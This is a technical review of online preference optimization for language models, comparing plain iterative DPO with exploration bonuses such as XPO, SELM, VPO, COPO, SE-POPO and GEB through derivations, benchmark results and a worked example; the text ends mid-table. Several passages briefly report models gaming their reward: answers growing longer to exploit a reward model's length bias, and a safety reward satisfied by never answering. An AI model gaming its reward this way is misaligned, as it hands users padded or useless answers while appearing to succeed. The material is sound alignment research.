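# Measured Gains of Explicit Exploration over Plain Iterative Online Preference Optimization

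## Online preference optimization and the baseline without exploration

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers, such as a judgment that answer A to a prompt is better than answer B, to make the model's output more useful to readers. It normally comes after developers have trained the model to predict text from a very large collection and then fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The field is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some of its methods involve little reinforcement learning and the feedback often comes from another model.

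The comparisons can come from a fixed collection (offline training) or from answers the model writes during training (online training). Online training has mostly produced better models, but many researchers suspect that it still wastes labels because the model keeps producing similar answers. They have therefore added explicit exploration, either through a bonus in the training objective for rarely tried answers or through a rule that picks the most informative pairs for labelling. Measuring the gain from these additions requires comparing them with the same training without exploration.

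### From preference labels to a training loss

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. Human labels are expensive, so most experiments use a stand-in, usually a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Whatever supplies the labels is called the oracle. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that the first one wins. The label is drawn at random with that probability, so the same pair can get opposite labels on two occasions.

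Nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, its reward, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the oracle prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 percent of the time.

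Training then looks for a model with a high average reward that stays close to where it started. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the model at the start of preference training. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

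with both averages over prompts and over the model's own answers. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference, and beta ($\beta$) sets the price of moving. Reward alone makes a poor target. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximize by never answering anything. A large beta keeps the model near its starting point. A small beta lets it go a long way, and most arguments for exploration concern small beta.

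For any given reward function $r$, the model that maximizes this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, avoids the sum. As Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, one solves the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that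 depends on the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y) = \beta\, \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average is over labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The quantity $h$ is beta times the log of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. The loss falls when $h$ rises for the winner relative to the loser, and the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on its weights. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two values of $h$, it can fall while the winner becomes less likely, provided the loser's probability drops faster.

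### The plain online loop

Offline DPO minimizes this loss on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Plain iterative DPO, the usual baseline in studies of exploration, collects its pairs as it goes. One round runs like this:

1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch, by ordinary random sampling.
2. The oracle labels each pair.
3. The new pairs join the data from earlier rounds.
4. Training minimizes the DPO loss on these data, and the resulting model starts the next round.

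Implementations differ in ways that can affect results as much as an exploration bonus. Some train only on the newest pairs. Xiong and colleagues keep the starting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in every round, whereas parallel work by Hoang Tran replaced it with the previous round's model. With a moving reference, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, and Xiong and colleagues note that this comes closer to maximizing the reward with no penalty. If a study changes both the reference rule and the bonus, its results cannot show which of the two helped.

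Rounds can also differ in length. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes online DPO as adding a single new pair before each update, and iterative DPO as taking a large batch from each model and updating fewer times. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole range with one parameter, $s$, the number of training steps between syncs of the latest weights to the copy of the model that generates answers. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, offline at $s = \infty$, and "semi-online" in between. A larger $s$ lets many machines generate answers in parallel without waiting for the next update.

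### Training through a reward model

The older way to optimize the same objective first fits a separate reward model. Its loss, again based on the Bradley-Terry model, is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over labelled pairs. A policy-gradient algorithm then has the language model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) write answers, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known example. It limits the size of each change and usually holds four networks in memory at once. This memory requirement is a large part of DPO's appeal to groups with modest hardware. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops one of the four networks and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

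REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by a number that measures how good the answer was. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a variant in which that number is the predicted probability that the answer beats a rival, minus one half. Training therefore raises the probability of answers with better than even odds of winning and lowers that of answers with worse odds. The method updates both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 labels. The versions tested without a reward model beat offline training but performed much worse than this one, so a gain over online DPO may not carry over to policy-gradient training.

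### Passive exploration and the heuristics already in the baseline

In the plain loop, new answers appear only through the randomness of sampling. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because nothing in the algorithm encourages variety. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of one in a million under the current model. Forty thousand samples for that prompt would have about a 4 percent chance of including it, and it can't be labeled until it is sampled. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticizes standard online sampling for the same reason. The problem is worst at small $\beta$, where the ideal model may give most of its probability to answers that the reference model hardly ever produces. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed can then grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

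Passive exploration still makes progress, because each update makes good answers somewhat more common in the next round's samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that DPO on the model's own answers improves coverage (the probability the model gives to the good answers it is meant to find) from round to round, once the batches exceed a certain size. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), is more modest, holding that online preference optimization mainly reshapes what a model already produces and does little to widen it. The two positions are compatible if the good answers had a low but not negligible probability from the start.

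Most working baselines also give sampling some help. Instead of labelling two random answers, they have the model write $K$ answers to a prompt, score them all, and pair the best with the worst. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, write the rule as

$$(y_w, y_l) = \underset{y_i,\, y_j}{\arg\max}\;\, p(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$$

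where $p$ is the preference model's prediction and both answers come from the $K$ samples. Under Bradley-Terry this picks the pair with the largest difference in reward. Lanchantin and colleagues use the same pairing and give simplicity and stability as their reasons.

Best-and-worst pairing is a crude form of exploration. If the model produces a certain kind of answer one time in eight, that kind appears in about 23 percent of random pairs but in 66 percent of groups of eight, and if it is good, the scoring will pick it out. But a group of eight will still almost never include an answer that the model produces one time in a million. Xie and colleagues accordingly describe competing DPO variants, including the recipe of Dong and colleagues, as relying on "passive or heuristic exploration".

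Active selection works on nearly the opposite principle, because the reward model can most confidently predict the label of the pair with the widest score gap and so learns little from it. For their exploring version, Asghari and colleagues train an ensemble of a hundred small reward predictors and send the pair on which the predictors disagree most for labelling. Their plain online version sends a random two of sixteen samples. It uses highest-against-lowest pairs only afterwards, when it updates the language model with scores from its own reward model.

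That difference affects how labels are counted. When the oracle is a reward model, scoring eight answers takes little compute, and a paper may record the result as one labelled pair. Human raters would need several comparisons to find the best and worst of eight. A baseline that chooses its pairs this way therefore gets more information from its oracle than the number of pairs suggests, and an exploration method will probably show a smaller gain over it than over a baseline that labels two random samples.

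### What the benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval 2 tests a model on 805 everyday instructions. A strong language model judges each answer against one from a fixed GPT-4 model, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard applies a similar procedure to 500 harder prompts from real users. Neither benchmark uses the training oracle as its judge, so a model cannot score well merely by learning that oracle's quirks unless the judge shares them.

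Win rate against the starting model is a narrower measure. Asghari and colleagues compute it on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. The trained model and the starting model each answer every prompt, the oracle gives the probability that the trained model's answer wins, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A value of one half means no progress. Because the same oracle supplied the training labels, the win rate measures how well the model has learned that oracle's preferences. This is the right quantity for a study of label efficiency, but it is a weaker guide to what people would think of the answers.

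### How much online training gains without exploration

An online run trains on answers from the current model, often uses more labels than an offline run, and may include deliberate exploration. Plain online training leaves out deliberate exploration, so any advantage it shows over offline training does not require an exploration bonus.

The most careful early comparison is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It used IPO, a close relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, on four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the oracle and labelled one fixed set of pairs. The offline runs trained directly on those pairs. The online runs fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it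 to label newly sampled answers, so they received no extra information from the oracle. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online runs generally had higher win rates. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, even though the offline results pooled a search over settings and the online results used a single configuration.

More varied data did not account for online training's advantage over offline training. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline model on them. That model saw exactly the same answers and labels, yet on most of the datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training (general chat was the exception). Training offline on answers from the finished online model helped even less. It seems to matter that the model trains on a pair while it is still likely to write such answers. Mild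 shuffling did no harm, so the timing need not be exact. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as models grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

Lanchantin and colleagues found the same pattern in a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used an off-the-shelf reward model as the oracle and no exploration bonus. The figures are percentages, with the judge in brackets.

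| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
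| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Going from offline to online DPO adds 12 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and judge. On three of the four measures, refreshing the answers every ten steps does about as well as refreshing them at every step. On mathematics problems, with correctness as the criterion, even refreshing every 100 steps ($s = 100$) matched fully online training. Two column headings in the paper's main results table are swapped, as a second table in the paper shows.

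These numbers do not isolate the effect of using the model's own current answers. The online runs drew 32 prompts per step from a set of 1,000 for up to 1,500 steps, producing as many as 48,000 fresh pairs, and the paper does not make clear how many distinct pairs the offline run had. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw answers grow longer during online training and say the model may have exploited the reward model's preference for longer answers.

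Asghari and colleagues compared plain online and offline algorithms at equal label counts, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 simulated labels. The online algorithm clearly beat the offline one, but they use "offline" in a narrower sense. All the labels in their offline algorithm concern answers from the starting model, but the policy still trains on its own fresh samples, scored by the reward model. Tang and colleagues would class this procedure as online. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of labeling the current policy's answers rather than the starting model's. The paper's headline figure, a more than tenfold reduction in the labels needed, comes from the version with active selection.

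The newest work adds the separate preference model as another factor. Zhang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models both offline and iteratively from the same labels. Averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred answers, the win rate was 63.3 percent for offline DPO and 72.7 percent for three rounds of iterative DPO. They then fitted a preference model to the offline data and trained the language model, still offline, to match both its predicted probabilities and the raw labels, which gave 68.0 percent. They call this comparable to iterative DPO, but by their own figures it recovers about half of the difference, with nearly five points still attributable to fresh answers. The result is also a little hard to reconcile with the work of Tang and colleagues, who found that preference models judge pairs more accurately than policies do,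 but that a policy's accuracy as a judge has almost no relation to the quality of its answers. Soft probabilities may help for some other reason, such as reducing the noise in single labels.

Online training depends heavily on the quality of the model that judges its outputs. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels, iterative DPO still led offline DPO by about five points. At 45 percent, it fell to 11.3 percent, against 37.6 for offline DPO, because every round trained on judgments from a preference model that had learned almost nothing. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training across languages, reports that online DPO also failed without artificial noise. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above its baseline on the paper's scale and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model learns to exploit the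 biases of an external reward model. That is plausible, though a single comparison cannot rule out poor settings for the online run.

On-policy samples, which are answers from the current model, account for a good part of the online advantage, and a separate preference model accounts for some of it. Extra labels may inflate the gap in particular studies, but online training wins without them. None of these results involved deliberate exploration. Xie and colleagues say explicitly that exploration addresses a separate problem: a method can train only on its own current answers and still fail if the starting model almost never produces the answer the method needs to find.

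## How exploration bonuses change the training loss

An exploration bonus leaves the iterative DPO loop unchanged and adds a term to the loss that is meant to shift probability toward answers the model has rarely tried. Most published terms have different formulas but nearly the same effect, which is to lower the probability of answers the model already produces often.

### Optimism

Labels determine the reward only for answers like those already compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the oracle has compared A with B several times but has never seen C. A reward function that scores C at −5 fits the labels as well as one that scores it at +5. An optimistic method acts on the +5 score, so the model produces C, and the next label either confirms that C is good or corrects the score.

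Reinforcement learning algorithms usually implement optimism by computing a range of plausible rewards for each option and using the top of the range. This is extremely hard for large neural networks, as Cen, Mei and colleagues point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024). Their method, VPO, and two others from May 2024 avoid the calculation. All three build on roughly the same rule for fitting a reward function after round $t$:

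$$r_{t+1} = \underset{r}{\arg\min}\; \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(r; \mathcal{D}_t) - \alpha \max_{\pi} J(\pi; r) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labels so far, $J(\pi; r)$ is the usual objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) with $r$ as the reward, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The first term favours reward functions that fit the labels, and the second favours those under which some model could achieve a high $J$.

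### The XPO term, step by step

As written, the rule requires finding the best possible model for every candidate reward function. Xie and colleagues reduce it to one extra line of code in a method called Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). Their starting point is the relation between a reward $r$ and its best model $\pi_r$ that also underlies DPO:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x)$$

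The right-hand side is the same for every answer $y$. It is also the highest value of the objective that any model can reach on prompt $x$, because averaging the left-hand side over the best model's own answers gives exactly $J$. The value can therefore be read off from any answer at all, including one drawn from the reference model. Writing $\tilde{y}$ for such an answer,

$$\max_\pi J(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[ r(x,\tilde{y}) - \beta \log \pi_r(\tilde{y} \mid x) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y} \mid x) \Big]$$

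The last term in the bracket does not depend on the model in training. XPO treats the first one, the reward of the reference model's answers, as fixed too. Only $-\beta \log \pi(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ remains, so a high value corresponds to a low probability for the reference model's answers. Adding this to the DPO loss gives the XPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) \; - \; \sum_i \log \sigma\big(h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

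Beta disappears into the constant $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ only the DPO loss is left.

Treating the reference answers' reward as fixed may look like sleight of hand, but Xie and colleagues also prove an identity that needs no approximation. Let $\pi^*$ be the best model under the true reward $r^*$. The shortfall of any model $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(\tilde{y}) - \log \pi^*(\tilde{y})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, \tilde{y} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(h(y) - r^*(y)) - (h(\tilde{y}) - r^*(\tilde{y}))\big]$$

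The first part shrinks as the model gives less probability to the reference model's answers, and the bonus reduces it directly. The second is the error in the model's implied reward $h$ when it compares its own answers with the reference model's. The DPO term reduces this error on the pairs already labelled, but the identity measures it on the answers the new model is about to produce, so it must be small there too. The guarantees for XPO therefore depend on how often the error can be large on new answers despite being small on the labelled pairs.

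Probabilities over all answers sum to one, so when the bonus lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, other answers must become more likely. The bonus does not specify which ones. Plain DPO also lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's answers, since this average is below its starting level whenever the model differs from its reference. The bonus therefore strengthens a tendency that plain DPO already has.

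### Why one answer of each pair comes from the reference model

Plain online DPO draws both answers from the current model, while XPO draws one from the current model and one from the reference model. XPO does this because the second part of the identity contains the difference between the model's errors on these two kinds of answer, and a label comparing one of each gives direct evidence about that difference. If both answers came from a current model that produced only a narrow set of similar answers, the labels would give little information about how that set compares with other answers. Xie and colleagues state that sampling both from the current model can stop exploration at small beta even when the reference model covers the good answers well. Their theory also allows the second answer to come from any other fixed source or from a mixture of all earlier models.

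Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, think it is a mistake in practice to pair an answer from the current model with one from the reference model. As the current model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels become predictable and carry little information. They tested this using iterative DPO without an exploration bonus. After two rounds, the win rate over the starting model was 87.0 percent with two current answers and 86.8 percent with one current and one reference answer. After three rounds, the rates were 91.2 and 89.4 percent. The average rewards in the same table favour the reference rule in round three, but the text and the paper's main results point the other way, so the two entries are probably swapped. The gap of about two points in win rate comes from one run, so it is only weak evidence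 for their argument.

Xie and colleagues may not have followed the rule in their experiments either. They describe taking three large batches of pairs "from $\pi^{(t)}$", the current model.

### One gradient step on three answers

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent. The current model is still identical to the reference model. Each answer has an adjustable score (a logit), and the model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. The reference model supplies A, the current model supplies B, and the oracle compares them. Beta and the step size are 1 and alpha is 0.4, all far larger than anyone would use in practice, so that one step has a visible effect.

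The DPO term raises the winner's logit by 0.5, lowers the loser's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. The XPO term acts on A, the reference model's answer, whether it won or lost. It lowers A's logit by $0.4 \times (1 - 0.70) = 0.12$ and raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, B's by $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$ and C's by $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$. The resulting probabilities, in percent, are as follows.

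| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 70.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| B wins, DPO only | 47.9 | 46.5 | 5.6 |
| B wins, with the XPO term | 42.6 | 51.6 | 5.8 |
| A wins, DPO only | 85.1 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| A wins, with the XPO term | 82.4 | 13.5 | 4.1 |

When the common answer wins, plain DPO cuts C's probability from 5.0 to 3.7 percent, even though no label involved C, and the bonus recovers about a third of that drop. When B wins, the bonus takes another five percentage points from A, but nearly all of them go to B. The push on an answer is proportional to its current probability, so an answer with a probability of one in a million gets a push of one millionth of alpha.

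The reference model draws C 5 percent of the time, and the XPO bonus then lowers C's logit by 0.38. In the other 95 percent of draws, the bonus raises C's logit by 0.02. These effects cancel exactly, as they do for A and B, so the bonus has no average effect on any of the three logits while the model still equals its reference. Once the two differ, the bonus changes each logit on average by alpha times the answer's current probability minus alpha times its reference probability, which amplifies whatever shift the labels have already caused.

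In the theory, each round instead finds the model that minimizes the whole loss. Suppose all the labels so far compare A with B. Raising C's logit does not affect the DPO term, which depends only on the gap between A and B, but it lowers the probability of A and hence the bonus term. The minimizer therefore shifts probability to C until it reaches the theory's limit on distance from the reference model. C then dominates the next round's samples and finally gets a label. This is the intended optimism, but a few small gradient steps come nowhere near producing it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, so descent may not find the minimum. They expect this problem to worsen as beta shrinks, which is also when they say exploration matters most.

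A real language model uses the same weights for all answers rather than a separate logit for each, so training it away from one common answer also affects thousands of similar ones. This may raise the probability of some rare answers far more than the example suggests, but it may equally raise the probability of nonsense.

### SELM and VPO

Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, arrives at almost the same loss. It measures optimism relative to the reference model, replacing $r(x,y)$ in the inner maximum with $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, where $y'$ is a reference answer. The loss becomes

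$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SELM}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Apart from the factor beta, this is the XPO term, but the training loop differs. XPO's experiments keep the starting model as the reference throughout, whereas SELM replaces the reference with the latest model after every round. In the example, this means SELM's bonus has no average effect at the start of every round, while XPO's bonus has no average effect only at the start of the first round. To build each training pair, SELM generates one new answer per prompt, ranks it against the two answers already in an offline dataset, and keeps the best and worst of the three, so some of its training data doesn't come from the model.

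Zhang, Yu and colleagues express the gradient of their bonus as an average over the current model's answers. The bonus lowers each answer's log-probability with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, so it acts most strongly on answers that training has already made less likely. They interpret this as a bias toward answers with high implied reward. It also favors what the model has learned so far, which is slightly odd for an exploration bonus.

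VPO starts from a gap in the shared rule. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no preference, because Bradley-Terry uses only differences, but it raises $\max_\pi J$ by that constant. The optimism term could therefore grow without limit while the model learned nothing. Cen and colleagues close the gap by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration" distribution of answers, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The highest attainable value then equals $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, and the loss is

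$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Setting $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in VPO gives SELM's term plus a constant, so VPO is the more general formula. It lets the designer choose which answers to push the model away from. Unlike XPO, VPO draws both answers of each pair from the current model. For offline training, Cen and colleagues flip the sign of the bonus, which then pulls the model toward the calibration answers. This is pessimism, the cautious counterpart of optimism, used when no new labels can correct a mistake.

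### COPO: counting what the model has tried

None of these terms keeps any record of which answers the oracle has seen. They treat probability under some earlier model as a proxy for it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, use the data themselves. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and for such a model one can compute the range of plausible rewards. The width of the range depends on how well past data cover an answer's features. If every prompt-answer pair has its own separate feature, they reduce the width to $1/\sqrt{N(x,y) + \lambda}$, where $N(x,y)$ counts how often the pair has appeared and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Their method, COPO, adds the average of this quantity over the model's own answers:

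$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y) + \lambda}}\right]$$

XPO lowers the probability of common answers without specifying which answers gain probability, while COPO directly raises the probability of the model's own answers that have low counts.

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so a literal count would be one or zero for nearly everything. COPO estimates a "pseudo-count" with a small neural network and a trick based on coin flips:

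1. Each time a prompt-answer pair appears in the data, the algorithm attaches a fresh random list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance.
2. The network learns to predict the list from the pair, with squared error as its loss.
3. If the same pair has appeared $m$ times with $m$ different lists, the best prediction is their average.
4. The average of $m$ coin flips has an expected square of $1/m$, because the pluses and minuses increasingly cancel. The mean square of the network's $d$ outputs therefore estimates $1/m$, and its square root is the bonus.

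A prompt-answer pair seen once gets a bonus of about 1, a pair seen four times about 0.5, and a pair seen a hundred times about 0.1. The network that produces the bonus has only two hidden layers, of 32 and 20 units. Its input is the last hidden state of a frozen language model, a list of numbers that represents the whole prompt and answer. Similar answers have similar hidden states and so share counts, which is the purpose of the design, but this also means that what counts as new depends on which answers the frozen model represents similarly. The derivation covers only pairs that have appeared at least once, so a high bonus is not guaranteed for an answer unlike anything in the data. The bonus there depends on how a very small network extrapolates.

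Like SELM, COPO builds its pairs from one new answer and two from the dataset. Bai and colleagues saw answers get longer in the last round of one set of runs. They suspect the bonus caused this, because lengthening an answer is an easy way to make it new.

### SE-POPO: optimism about winning

Chen and colleagues apply optimism to the probability of winning a comparison instead of the reward, because the logistic function flattens when the gap between rewards is large. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a reward of 10, a decent one 7 and a poor one 0. Against the poor answer, the best wins 99.995 percent of the time and the decent one 99.91 percent. Telling the best and decent answers apart from these comparisons would take thousands of labels, and the number grows exponentially with the range of rewards. When the two are compared directly, the best answer wins 95 percent of the time.

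Their method, SE-POPO, therefore changes both the bonus and the sampling. Training runs in intervals. Within an interval, the second answer of each pair comes from a fixed model, the sampler $\pi_{\text{sam}}$. The first sampler is the reference model, and each interval's result becomes the sampler for the next, so the opponent improves along with the model. The bonus is the model's predicted win rate against the sampler:

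$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

The training algorithm maximizes the exploration bonus, so the bonus enters the loss with a minus sign. Computing its gradient requires new answers from the model at every update, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Reweighting old answers instead led to very poor results. The version they ran drops the model's own answer and keeps $\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}[\sigma(-h(x,y'))]$. They prove that the two versions differ by an amount at most proportional to $\beta$.

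The simplified bonus rises as the sampler's answers become less likely, just as XPO's does. Unlike XPO's, it levels off, because $\sigma$ cannot exceed 1, but it does so slowly when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer's probability must fall by a factor of about 15,000 before the bonus loses a fifth of its initial slope. Until then, the term is close to XPO's with a smaller coefficient. In practice, the moving sampler is probably the larger change. Chen and colleagues note that terms of this kind encourage longer answers. In their experiments, models trained with XPO and SE-POPO wrote answers about 4 percent longer than those of plain DPO.

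### The objection that the bonus is constant

In October 2025 *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, by Wendi Li, Changdae Oh and Sharon Li, challenged the foundations of these methods. Its central lemma concerns the shared rule, and the proof takes two lines. The highest attainable value for a prompt is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which equals $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}]$. DPO represents the reward through the model, as $r = \beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting this gives

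$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \beta \log 1 = 0$$

The bonus is zero for every model, so adding it to the loss changes nothing. Penalties other than the usual KL divergence give a worse result. Under the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models, the formal bonus becomes $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, which is XPO's term with the opposite sign. This bonus pulls the model back toward the reference.

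The lemma is correct, but under the usual penalty it refutes less than it first appears to, because it depends on the same free constant that led Cen and colleagues to calibrate the reward. DPO's representation fixes this constant so that the highest value is always zero, while VPO's calibration fixes it so that the value varies with the model. SELM achieves the same effect as VPO by subtracting a reference answer's reward, and XPO's identity does not use the shared rule. Li, Oh and Li discuss all three corrections in an appendix, call them adaptations or approximations, and accept that the resulting losses work. "Approximation" is not quite accurate for VPO and SELM, whose papers include the correction in the stated objective. The criticism applies better to VPO's implementation, which replaces the calibration distribution with rejected answers. Those answers change with the model, but the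 definition requires a fixed distribution. Li, Oh and Li are also right that none of the three corrections carries over to other penalties.

They propose a test for whether a bonus $B$ is optimistic:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y \mid x)} \left( \frac{\partial B}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)} \right) < 0$$

The inner derivative is the upward push that the bonus gives to an answer's probability. The outer derivative measures how that push changes with $\pi_s$, which is how often past rounds sampled the answer. A negative sign means rarer answers get a stronger push. Past frequency is hard to compute, so the reference model's probability replaces it as $\pi_s$. The sign is negative for XPO's term.

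The paper's general exploratory bonus (GEB) is a family of terms designed to pass this test under many penalties. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[u(x,y)]$, where $u$ can be any function that falls as $\pi(y \mid x)$ rises and satisfies a lower bound slightly stricter than positivity. The paper tests three choices of $u$, which give bonuses of $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ up to constants. Choosing $u = 1 - \log \pi$ recovers the term used by XPO and SELM.

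Passing the test does not guarantee that probability moves toward rare answers. The test changes the reference probability while holding the model's probability fixed, but at the start of training the two are equal. In the three-answer example, the average pushes on the logits of A, B and C at that point, per unit of bonus strength, are:

| Bonus | A (70%) | B (25%) | C (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log \pi$ (XPO, SELM) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
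| $-\pi$ | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| $1/\pi$ | +1.10 | −0.25 | −0.85 |
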